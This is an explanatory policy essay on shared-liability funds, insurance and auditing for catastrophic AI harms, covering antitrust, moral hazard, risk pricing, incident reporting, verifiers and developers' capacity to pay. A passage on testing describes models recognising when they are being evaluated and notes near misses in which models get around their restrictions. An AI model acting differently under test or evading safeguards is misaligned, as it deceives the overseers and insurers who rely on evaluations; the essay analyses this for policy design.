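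American courts judge many agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably pass this test. An agreement on how to test for biological weapons risks looks fairly safe legally, but an agreement to delay new models looks much riskier because it would also protect the companies from competition.

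An article in Lawfare argues that the mere perception of a threat from antitrust enforcers can deter companies from cooperating. The government's 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors are no longer in force. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department asked for comments on whether to issue new ones, according to the Mercatus Center (2026). Friedman's suggested antitrust exemption would remove the legal doubt, but it would need to be narrow, because large developers might otherwise agree on safety rules that small ones couldn't afford.

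A mutual insurer might face fewer antitrust obstacles, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law. Trout points out that the exemption doesn't cover boycotts, so a mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer. The exemption also covers only the business of insurance, and it isn't clear that an agreement to delay a model would count as insurance business.

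The nuclear industry is the closest precedent, and it only partly supports Friedman. In 1975 Congress made reactor operators share the cost of large accidents, but Trout notes that they set up no effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island in 1979. Four years is a short test, but sharing the cost didn't seem to be enough on its own. The operators acted after an accident turned the public and regulators against the whole industry.

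Three Mile Island also showed that companies with a shared interest may hide problems. The plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. They settled abruptly, under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. Members of an AI fund would have an extra reason to hide problems, because they would all save money if victims couldn't prove what had gone wrong.

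Brewer and colleagues' comparison of life insurers is better evidence for Friedman. In states where taxpayers didn't pay for failures, insurers held more risky assets, but they also held more capital to absorb losses, and investors judged them less risky overall. But the states may have differed in other ways.

Healthy pension sponsors didn't police weak ones. They had little means or reason to, because the law kept the best information about the riskiest plans secret and each sponsor's share of a failure was tiny. Frontier developers would have far more at stake, so the pension record is weak evidence of whether they would watch each other.

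### When does insurance make companies safer?

An insurer or mutual could do the monitoring that rivals can't. The tank insurers monitored well enough to prevent more harm than their cover encouraged, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. Trout also describes the reverse, a net hazard effect, in which the cover encourages more harm than the insurer prevents. A less careful AI developer might run shallower safety tests or respond more slowly to an incident, as the memo on compulsory AI insurance suggests.

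Car insurance has made drivers less careful in some cases and more careful in others. One study that Trout cites found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers bought insurance. Another found that drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Pollution insurance has also had mixed effects. Cover for frequent, small pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as oil spills seemed to make them more careful.

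Trout gives two reasons why insurance might work better for disasters. An insurer can't wait to learn from past claims if one accident could ruin it, so it has to study the risk in advance. People also tend to ignore very unlikely dangers whether or not they have insurance, so insurance does less to reduce their care. Trout cites a laboratory experiment in which moral hazard was weaker for very unlikely losses.

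In the earlier example, insurance could make the developer more careful than it is today. Suppose an insurer covered the $20 billion of losses above the developer's own $50 billion. If the insurer could see the extra testing and cut the premium to match, the developer would save another $0.2 billion, making the testing worth $0.7 billion to the developer. If the insurer couldn't see the testing, the testing would still be worth $0.5 billion to the developer.

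Trout reports that scholars agree mutuals generally control moral hazard better than investor-owned insurers. Members keep the savings when losses fall, know their own industry and can put pressure on one another. Most of the best-known cases of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals. Nuclear operators already had liability insurance from a pool of ordinary insurers when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and Trout thinks this may count in favour of the mutual they formed later.

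Part of the advantage of mutuals may come from the kinds of industries that form them. Large law firms and nuclear operators already faced similar risks and had reputations to protect before they started insuring each other. AI developers compete much more fiercely than nuclear operators did, and a mutual with five members might find it awkward to raise the premium of a member that sits on its board.

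Negligence liability could also weaken a mutual's incentive to raise safety standards. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A mutual that insured every frontier developer might therefore prefer to keep the industry's standards modest, since higher ones would make more of its members liable. Trout expects such an insurer to help the worst companies catch up but to have less interest in improving the best ones. Strict liability would remove this problem, because a developer would have to pay for the harm it caused even if its practices were common in the industry.

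Trout expects national compensation funds to produce the worst moral hazard and no regulatory effect. The main example is the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which is financed by a flat tax per barrel. Trout considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation. This judgement rests on theory and common sense, but the fuel tank study by Yin and colleagues supports it. More than 30 states were still running tank funds when the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* appeared.

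An AI guaranty fund with an exhaustion threshold would be better than those funds at keeping developers careful, because a developer would lose everything before its rivals paid. But the fund would not make developers more careful than they are today unless it also had inspectors or risk-based charges.

### What cyber insurance suggests

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage companies to reduce the risk. They rely heavily on the history of cyber insurance, where insurers for years judged customers mostly by long annual questionnaires that the customers filled in themselves.

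Some cyber insurers may even have made security worse. After a data breach, they sometimes provided lawyers who stopped the outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to lose a lawsuit, but also less likely to learn how the attackers got in.

Trout accepts that this happened but argues that cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require some basic protections, such as a second login step. Laws that force companies to disclose breaches have also made breaches harder to hide. Trout wants similar disclosure rules for AI. California's S.B. 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to report their safeguards, though Schwarcz and Wolff note that, unlike a bill vetoed the year before, it doesn't focus on making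 developers liable for harm.

The cyber evidence is a serious problem for any scheme that depends on insurers to make developers safer. It matters less for a fund with an exhaustion threshold, which leaves the developer with as much to lose as before, even without inspections. If compulsory insurance covered a developer's first $2 billion of losses and the insurer didn't monitor the company, the company would have little financial reason to prevent a $1 billion accident, though it would still lose everything in a $200 billion one.

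Trout also notes that sceptics accept specialised insurers can be effective. A developers' mutual would be a specialised insurer, but its members would still share an interest in keeping damaging reports out of court, so it would need the same disclosure rules.

### Would the government step in anyway?

Charity hazard is the tendency of a company to take more risks, or go without insurance, because it expects the government to rescue it. Trout thinks it could affect AI if a disaster were large enough to force the government to act and the government saw the industry as too important to lose. Both conditions seem plausible, as administrations of both American parties have increasingly treated AI as vital to security and the economy. But a disaster might also turn the public against AI and lead to strict regulation instead of a bailout.

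The effect of a government rescue on a developer's incentive to test depends on who gets rescued. If the government pays the victims after the developer goes bankrupt, the developer still loses its $50 billion, and the testing is still worth $0.5 billion to it. If the owners think there is a 50% chance that the government will save the company and their shares, they expect to lose $25 billion on average, and the testing is worth $0.25 billion. Emergency loans and generous government contracts would have a similar effect, even if nobody called them a bailout.

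A guaranty fund could reduce the expectation of a government rescue, because victims would have another source of money and the government would be under less pressure to pay them. It could also let a bankrupt developer's shareholders lose everything without leaving victims uncompensated. Trout argues that the American nuclear and terrorism programmes also persuaded private companies to accept more of the risk below a certain level by clearly promising government help above it.

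But a government promise also makes the rescue an official commitment, and governments rarely charge properly for it. The terrorism programme collects nothing in advance, and Trout cites evidence that it created more moral hazard among insurers than similar programmes in other rich countries. Concern about charity hazard also led Congress to phase out the government's original promise to cover nuclear accidents and make the industry share the cost instead.

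An industry fund can lead people to hope for a government rescue even if the government has no legal duty to provide one, as the multiemployer pension bailout showed. If an AI fund promised full compensation and then ran short, Congress would face similar pressure to cover the shortfall.

A fund could also spread the financial damage from one developer to the others. If a $200 billion accident bankrupted one developer, the fund would leave four others owing $37.5 billion each, perhaps while investors were selling their shares. A government that might have let one company fail would find it much harder to let five fail together, so it might waive the charge or lend them the money. If developers expected that, each would have less reason to police the others.

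## Can an AI developer's contribution be matched to the risk it creates?

Risk-based premiums could make AI developers more careful, but only if someone can measure the risk. Pension insurers can start from a plan's shortfall, although companies like Bethlehem Steel made theirs look smaller on paper. An AI guaranty fund would have no comparable figure to start from. It would have to estimate how likely a developer is to cause a disaster and how much the disaster would cost, with almost no past cases to learn from.

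Insurers match premiums to risk by estimating the parts of the risk separately. Trout and colleagues suggest multiplying the average cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses AI, then adjusting the result for the system's safeguards, the customer's industry and the chance that one fault affects many customers at once. Suppose a bank's AI agent handles a million conversations a year, one in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000. The insurer might take off 20% for good safeguards, then add 50% because mistakes in finance are expensive, then add 25% for the chance of a shared fault. The total is now $300,000. If the insurer wants to keep a fifth of the premium as its margin, it charges $375,000.

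An insurer can make a reasonable guess at each of those numbers for a bank's customer service agent, but not at the chance that a new model will help somebody build a biological weapon.

### Charging by size

The easiest things to measure are the computing power used to train a model, its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the developer's revenue. Friedman would divide shared liability according to computing power and AI revenue. Both give some idea of how much harm a developer could do, since models trained with more computing power are usually more capable, and models with more customers have more chances to cause harm.

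Each measure has gaps that a developer could exploit. A company can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or improve a finished model with a little extra training, and get far more capability than the computing power used in training suggests. Few developers publish parameter counts, and newer models often outperform older ones with more parameters. AI revenue is hard to measure at a company like Google, which builds AI into products that earn money from advertising. Revenue also leaves out models that a developer uses only internally, which could include its most dangerous one.

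Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests charging developers for "effective compute", computing power multiplied by a factor for how efficiently their algorithms use it. If a developer doubles its efficiency, the same training run counts as twice as much compute. A government agency would estimate the factor, although developers keep their best algorithms secret.

Even a perfect measure of a developer's size would not show how careful it is. The developer in the earlier example is worth $50 billion and has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion loss. If that is the chance each year, the fund's expected cost is $3 billion a year, because it would pay the $150 billion that the developer couldn't. A charge of 10% of revenue would cover that if the developer earns $30 billion a year.

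| What the developer does | Charge based on revenue | Charge based on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Halves the risk by testing more | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Halves its sales, which also halves the risk | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The extra testing costs $1.2 billion. Under the revenue charge, it is still worth only $0.5 billion to the developer, so the developer skips it. Under the risk-based charge, the developer also saves $1.5 billion in contributions, which raises the value of the testing to $2 billion, as much as it is worth to society. The revenue charge discourages the developer from selling AI but does not reward it for making AI safer.

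The government used to charge nuclear plant operators a fee for its promise to cover accidents. It set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. Trout points out that this can't have encouraged operators to be more careful, except when they chose how big a plant to build.

### Testing the models

Trout and colleagues would use ordinary performance tests to estimate how often a system fails, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break it, to estimate how bad a failure could be. Both directly examine what the current system can do and how it fails, whereas claims data describe older systems. This matters because the length of tasks AI agents can finish alone has been doubling about every four months.

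Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that benchmarks aren't fit for setting premiums. Benchmarks measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, but an insurer wants to know how often it fails and whether many customers would suffer the same failure at once. Developers also increasingly shape their models around the tests, which inflates the scores. Gallagher Re adds that insurers can't sensibly price a model that outsiders can't test, such as Mythos, which Anthropic released only to selected partners.

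Rare failures are hard to find even with honest testing. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in 10 million requests. If it answers a billion requests a day, it will give dangerous help about 100 times daily. But testers would need to make about 30 million requests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10 million.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. AI models can learn to spot tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.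 Newer models may well be better at this.

If a model can recognise a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it behaves with real customers, though recognising the test doesn't prove that the model will behave better during it. A fund that gave discounts for good scores might therefore reward developers whose models were best at spotting tests. Records of real use would help. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get data from model providers, such as how often safety filters block requests and which tools agents use.

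### Learning from incidents

Incident records show what went wrong. CSIS wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to run an anonymous database modelled on the one for American aviation, which receives tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year. Pilots report their own mistakes partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. CSIS would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

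Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give them 15 days, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains that reportable incidents under the draft include theft of a model's weights (its parameters), failure of its safeguards and loss of control over it.

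These records would be more useful for pricing common losses than disasters. Trout and colleagues note that public databases rarely give the cost of an incident, and that an AI agent can fail without anyone noticing because its wrong answers look plausible. For disasters, a fund would have to rely on near misses, such as cases where a model got around its restrictions but did no damage.

Charging developers for the near misses they report could discourage reporting. If each report added $10 million to a developer's contribution, its staff would have a reason to decide that an event wasn't serious enough to report. A fund could avoid this by using reports to set the industry's total contribution and charging individual developers extra only for incidents they hid. But then a developer with many near misses would pay no more than one with few.

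CSIS argues that companies can share AI incidents more freely than software vulnerabilities, because knowing that a chatbot invented a medical code doesn't help attackers. This is less true of the incidents that would matter most to a guaranty fund. For example, a detailed report on how someone got a model to help with a biological weapon would need to stay secret.

### Using insurers' prices

A fund could also ask insurers what they would charge to cover each developer, and set contributions in proportion to those prices. Insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk, so they have a financial reason to investigate it that a paid consultant lacks.

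Nuclear insurance provides the best evidence that contributions can be matched to risk. American Nuclear Insurers inspects and rates each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the federal regulator's findings and with a safety index from the operators' own institute. Insurers also estimated the overall risk well. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

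The record for cyber insurance is mixed. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, claims came to only 32.4% of American cyber premiums, below the 40% to 60% that insurers usually aim for. This suggests that insurers charged enough in total, helped by exclusions for the worst losses. But Trout concedes that it is little evidence of whether they charged each customer the right price, as a risk-based fund would need to do.

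Insurers have also missed some dangers. Before September 11, commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but it surprised insurers that covered business interruption. An AI disaster might take a form that no insurer had considered.

Insurance quotes are only useful if the policies cover the losses the fund is meant to cover. A developer could get a low quote from an insurer that excluded biological weapons, or from a captive insurer it owns. Gallagher Re warns that, without better tests, insurers may treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. The largest companies would then get lower quotes even if they were no safer.

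### Asking the developers

Developers know more about their models than any insurer does, but they would have to pay more if they reported a high risk. Trout's 2024 paper proposes a way to get honest estimates from them for a compulsory government programme that covers catastrophic losses and charges developers a fee for each large training run. An industry fund could set contributions in the same way.

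1. A government agency estimates how much damage each type of disaster would do.
2. The agency surveys developers and a much larger number of independent experts. It might ask how likely a disaster is within a certain period, for a model trained with a certain amount of computing power.
3. Everyone gives their own estimate and predicts how the others will answer.
4. The agency pays people whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted.
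5. It uses the probabilities and the damage estimates to set fees until the next survey, perhaps a year later. When it calculates a developer's fee, it can leave out that developer's own answer.
6. Only developers that took part in the last survey can train a new frontier model.

The fourth step uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It scores an answer by how common it is compared with what the group predicted. Suppose the group predicted that 25% of people would say the risk is above 1%, but 40% say so. That answer is 1.6 times as common as predicted, so it earns a positive score (the logarithm of 1.6). The other 60% say the risk is 1% or lower, but the group predicted 75%. Their answer is 0.8 times as common as predicted, so it earns a negative score. The full method also rewards accurate predictions of how others will answer.

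Experts do best by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An engineer who has seen a model get around its safeguards will expect other experts to have seen similar things. The engineer therefore expects "above 1%" to be more common than the group predicts, and gives that answer. This works only if the engineer believes most others will answer honestly, which is why Trout wants independent experts to make up a large majority.

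Leaving a developer's own answer out of the calculation of its fee removes its reason to understate the risk. But it also gives the developer a reason to exaggerate, because a higher estimate raises its rivals' fees. The developers could instead agree to give low answers together. Trout would fine them heavily for colluding and reward whistleblowers. Independent experts are a large majority of the respondents, which limits the damage from dishonest answers but also reduces the influence of the developers' inside knowledge.

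A bigger problem is that the sample question in the second step mentions computing power but not safeguards. A fee based on that question would be about the same for two developers who trained models of the same size, even if one was much more careful. The survey would need questions about each developer's precautions, which independent experts know much less about.

The method also rewards people for agreeing more than expected, without checking whether they were right. If every expert overlooked a danger, nobody would lose money for it. Trout says the available studies support the theory but that it needs more tests. In 2025, Trout still thought that using methods like this to set government premiums would take considerable work.

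Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through a matching scheme that favours projects with several backers. The usual formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If one developer gives a project $100 million, the project gets $100 million. If four developers give $25 million each, it gets $400 million, of which the government pays $300 million. This would give developers a reason to fund research that helps all of them, but they might pretend to support each other's projects to get the extra money.

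### Is a crude charge good enough?

Cyber insurers based their prices mostly on things that were easy to check, such as a customer's size and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff suggest that AI insurers may also struggle to measure how risky each company's technology is, and the same doubt applies to a guaranty fund setting developers' contributions.

Trout accepts most of this but thinks crude prices would still help. Companies racing for market share probably release AI products faster and more widely than is good for society. A charge based on size would make them pay some of the expected cost of a disaster now, which might slow them down a little. It could also raise enough money, as PBGC's premiums eventually did even though they did not depend on how likely a company was to fail.

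This is a reasonable argument for a fund meant mainly to pay victims. It is weaker for one meant to prevent disasters, because a size-based charge discourages safe uses of AI as much as dangerous ones. Customers might also switch to foreign developers that don't pay into the fund.

A fund could encourage testing without measuring the risk exactly. In the earlier example, the testing costs $1.2 billion and is worth $0.5 billion to the developer, so any discount above $0.7 billion, or about 23% of its $3 billion contribution, would persuade it to test. The fund would need to know only that the testing was worth encouraging, not whether it cut the risk to 1% or to 1.3%. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security.

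The fund could also refuse to cover a developer that didn't take basic precautions, as cyber insurers do with customers that don't use two-factor authentication. In both cases, somebody would have to check that the developer had done what it promised.

### Who would check?

CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against measurable safety standards. Connecticut became the first state to adopt the idea when its General Assembly passed *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The state will approve up to five verifiers for a pilot programme that takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031. Each applicant must propose which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure that risk.

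Developers don't have to take part. If they do, they can use the verification as evidence when somebody sues them for an injury or property damage of the kind it covered. They lose this benefit if they acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction it required. The state can remove a verifier if a model the verifier approved causes the harm the verifier was supposed to check for and the verifier's methods were to blame.

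The federal draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a federally licensed verifier to audit them at least every six months. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says verifiers would assess how well developers limit risks from cyberattacks, from biological and other weapons, and from loss of control. These are close to the risks that a guaranty fund would price.

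The White House has taken a voluntary approach. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord behind these deadlines is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

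Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote the catastrophe bond proposal, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and could switch agencies if they didn't like a rating. Developers could shop for a lenient verifier in the same way.

CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public licence that they could lose. It adds that an insurer relying on a verifier's work would still have its own money at risk. CSIS also says that bills in Connecticut and Ohio would bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check, but Connecticut's act contains no explicit ban. Applicants only have to describe their conflict-of-interest policies. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the verifier model, paid for the CSIS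 study.

This reply is only partly convincing. The Securities and Exchange Commission had recognised the main rating agencies since 1975 and gained power to supervise them in 2006, but the agencies still gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed. Government examiners also sometimes miss problems, as they did at the two banks that failed in March 2023. The federal draft would also protect verifiers from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, so a lenient verifier might lose its licence but wouldn't have to compensate victims.

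It might be better to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a similar change with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

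An AI guaranty fund could likewise choose each developer's verifier and pay it out of members' contributions. But checking a frontier model is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and many of the people who can do it have worked for the developers or hope to.

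## How large a loss could AI developers cover together, and which losses would count?

A fund's members have to be able to pay its bills, however the fund splits them. The layered schemes described earlier would make the industry responsible for losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars. A $20 billion pool could pay Anthropic's copyright settlement 13 times, but it would cover only part of the losses from the disasters that people cite when arguing for such a fund. The Katrina and $16 trillion figures below come from Friedman, and the others come from Trout and colleagues.

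| Loss | Estimated cost | Share a $20 billion pool would pay |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, deaths and property only | $56 billion | 36% |
| A hypothetical AI catastrophe, direct damage only | $100 billion | 20% |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 16% |
| September 11 attacks, including lost economic output | $150 billion | 13% |
| COVID-19, health losses in the United States | Over $10 trillion | Under 0.2% |
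| COVID-19, total cost to the United States | $16 trillion | About 0.1% |

The Katrina figure is in 2005 dollars. In today's money the hurricane cost about $200 billion, and the pool would pay a tenth of it.

The pool could fully cover losses below $20 billion, which might include a faulty model update that corrupted records at thousands of companies or an attack that cut one city's power for a few days. It would run out early in an attack on national infrastructure. It would make almost no difference in a pandemic started with a model's help, where losses could reach $16 trillion, about half of what the American economy produces in a year.

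A fund would not have to pay for everything a disaster costs, though. Most of the September 11 total was lost output, which Trout and colleagues attribute mainly to fear changing people's spending. American courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses from people who suffered no injury or property damage, so a hotel usually couldn't recover the income it lost when tourists stayed home. Trout and colleagues think their $100 billion catastrophe could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it caused a slowdown. The fund would need to pay at most about $100 billion, and everyone else would bear the losses from the slowdown.

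A fund also wouldn't prevent one of the main causes of such a slowdown, the loss of insurance that lenders require. After September 11, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects. A guaranty fund doesn't replace such policies for solvent businesses.

### What could the developers pay?

Twenty billion dollars is modest compared with what the largest developers own. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At the end of June, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more among companies that aren't banks (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). Anthropic's share sale in November added almost $80 billion, bringing the total to about $210 billion, minus whatever it has spent since June. If five developers split a $20 billion bill equally, Anthropic's $4 billion share would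 be about 2% of its cash.

But the company has already promised much of this money to its suppliers. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that the company's leases and other computing contracts commit it to $900 billion of spending over several years, with $70 billion due within a year. Mowshowitz put the total at about $800 billion.

Profits are much smaller. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate it would earn about $7 billion a year, so it could pay the $4 billion with about seven months of profits. A $100 billion bill would take more than 13 years of profits or about half its cash.

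A fund with an exhaustion threshold might therefore pay nothing in the $100 billion catastrophe if one of the richest developers caused it. The fund would matter more if a poorer member caused the loss, or if the loss were several times larger.

Victims would also have to compete with a bankrupt developer's other creditors, as PBGC does when a pension sponsor fails. If a developer failed with $100 billion in assets, owing $100 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers for cancelled computing contracts, each creditor would get 25 cents on the dollar. Victims would receive $25 billion and suppliers $75 billion, so the fund would owe victims the remaining $75 billion even though the developer's assets equaled the damage it did.

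Google, Microsoft and Meta have large businesses besides AI and could afford a bill in the tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI doesn't plan to sell shares to the public until 2027, so outsiders know less about what it could pay.

### Share value can vanish along with the money to pay claims

The developers' market value far exceeds their cash. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, to $97.17, according to AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). That valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The headline of Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives a lower figure, probably because it counts fewer shares.

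Investors considered the day a success, but the company's value rose above $2 trillion and then fell by at least $250 billion before the market closed, which is more than Hurricane Katrina cost.

Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation is 26 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate, so most of it reflects what investors expect the company to earn in future. If a catastrophe halved that revenue, and investors then valued the company at only five times what was left, it would be worth about $170 billion. Before the catastrophe, it could have raised $100 billion by creating about 6% more shares. Afterwards it would need to create about 60% more, and few people would buy them while the claims were still growing.

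BP lost about half its market value in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but it could still pay for the damage because it had a steady income and oil fields to sell. An AI developer mainly has its models, its staff and leased computers. Regulators might order the model that caused the harm offline, and the staff could leave.

The fund's other members might lose value too. Anthropic told investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage its business through a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models weren't involved (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Companies list risks broadly in these documents, but something similar has happened in the nuclear industry. After the Fukushima accident, Japan charged all its nuclear operators for part of the compensation,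 while safety concerns kept almost all of their reactors shut for years.

Governments can also cut a developer's revenue even when no accident has occurred. In February 2026, after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's technology, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using it (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

Developers also do a lot of business with each other. Anthropic buys computing power from Google and SpaceX, and it relies on SpaceX and Microsoft for a large part of its revenue. If Anthropic failed, Google would have to pay the fund just as it lost a customer that had promised to spend billions of dollars. A member's market value is therefore a poor guide to what the fund could collect from it after a disaster.

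### Five members instead of thousands

An American fund would probably have five or six members: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and perhaps Microsoft. PBGC, by contrast, can spread a loss over thousands of employers. If 10,000 companies shared a $20 billion shortfall equally, each would pay $2 million. If one of five AI developers failed and left the same shortfall, the other four would owe $5 billion each. If one of those four couldn't pay, the remaining three would owe about $6.7 billion each.

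With so few members, the fund would also see few losses. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance a year of a disaster it can't pay for, and the chances are independent. The fund would have no claims in about nine years out of ten, but a single claim might use up all its money. PBGC, by contrast, takes over failed plans every year, so it keeps learning what they cost.

A fund that collected money in advance might not have time to fill up. If each of the five developers paid $400 million a year, the pool would take ten years to reach $20 billion. If each also had an independent 2% chance of a disaster every year, there would be a 64% chance of at least one disaster during those ten years. The real risk could be much lower than 2%, and it probably isn't independent, because developers use similar training methods and the same attackers may target several of them.

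### Developers outside the fund

A government can make a company join a fund only if it has some power over it. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. If a criminal used one to attack an American hospital chain, an American court might rule against the developer, but the victims would struggle to collect because Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments.

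The same problem arises when the developer is American and the victims aren't. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open-weight model from a developer such as Meta. If the chatbot gives patients wrong advice, the local company may well be liable, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer would owe anything. Tran considers pooling compensation across borders but thinks rivalry between countries over AI makes an agreement hard to reach.

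Open-weight models are difficult for a fund to handle even when the developer can be required to join. The developer gives the model away, so a contribution based on AI revenue might be close to zero. The developer also can't monitor how people use the model, restore safeguards they have removed or take the model back.

If the fund refused to cover models that developers give away, it would leave out the ones they control least. If it covered them, developers that sell access to their models would pay for harm done by the free ones. Britain accepts a similar unfairness when the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers with money that insured drivers pay through their insurers. That works because the great majority of drivers have insurance. It would work less well for AI if a large share of users switched to free models from companies that paid nothing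 into the fund.

### Would the developer owe anything?

PBGC rarely has to decide whether a failed plan owes its members money. A pension is a fixed debt, and the agency can calculate it from the plan's rules and each worker's record.

When AI harms someone, no one yet owes that person a debt. If attackers used a model to shut down a power grid and hospital patients died, the patients' families would have to prove that a model had helped, which developer had made it, and that the developer had broken a legal duty. They would also have to prove that this breach had caused the deaths, even though criminals had chosen to attack. The developer's ability to pay would matter only after the families had proved this.

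Data breach victims have usually sued the company that was breached. Saunders-Medina (2025), in *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that participants in a RAND panel thought these lawsuits could shift to developers whose AI tools attackers misuse, which would be a major change in the law. Several said that courts and regulators still had to clarify the standard. State courts may also disagree with one another.

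How often victims win in court affects safety as well as compensation. In the earlier example, extra testing costs $1.2 billion and is worth $2 billion to the developer and its four rivals together if victims always win. If victims win one time in five, the testing is worth only $0.4 billion, so the five companies would have no financial reason to pay for it even if they shared the cost. Shared liability would then have little effect on developers' behaviour or on what victims receive, as Friedman warned.

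### A bill that would create the debt

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from July 2026 that states could adopt, would remove some of these obstacles. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
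- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

Under the bill, the developer couldn't argue in its defence that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, a victim could collect full damages from any one of them. The bill would also override contract terms that limit liability, such as the cap in OpenAI's business terms.

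It would apply to any frontier model that people could use in the state, including foreign ones, although the state would still have to collect the money. Developers that released a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm, which can be the hardest part. After Three Mile Island, about 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on radiation. Courts dismissed their claims for lack of evidence, and strict liability wouldn't have helped them. The bill is also unclear about whether a model "causes" harm when a criminal uses it.

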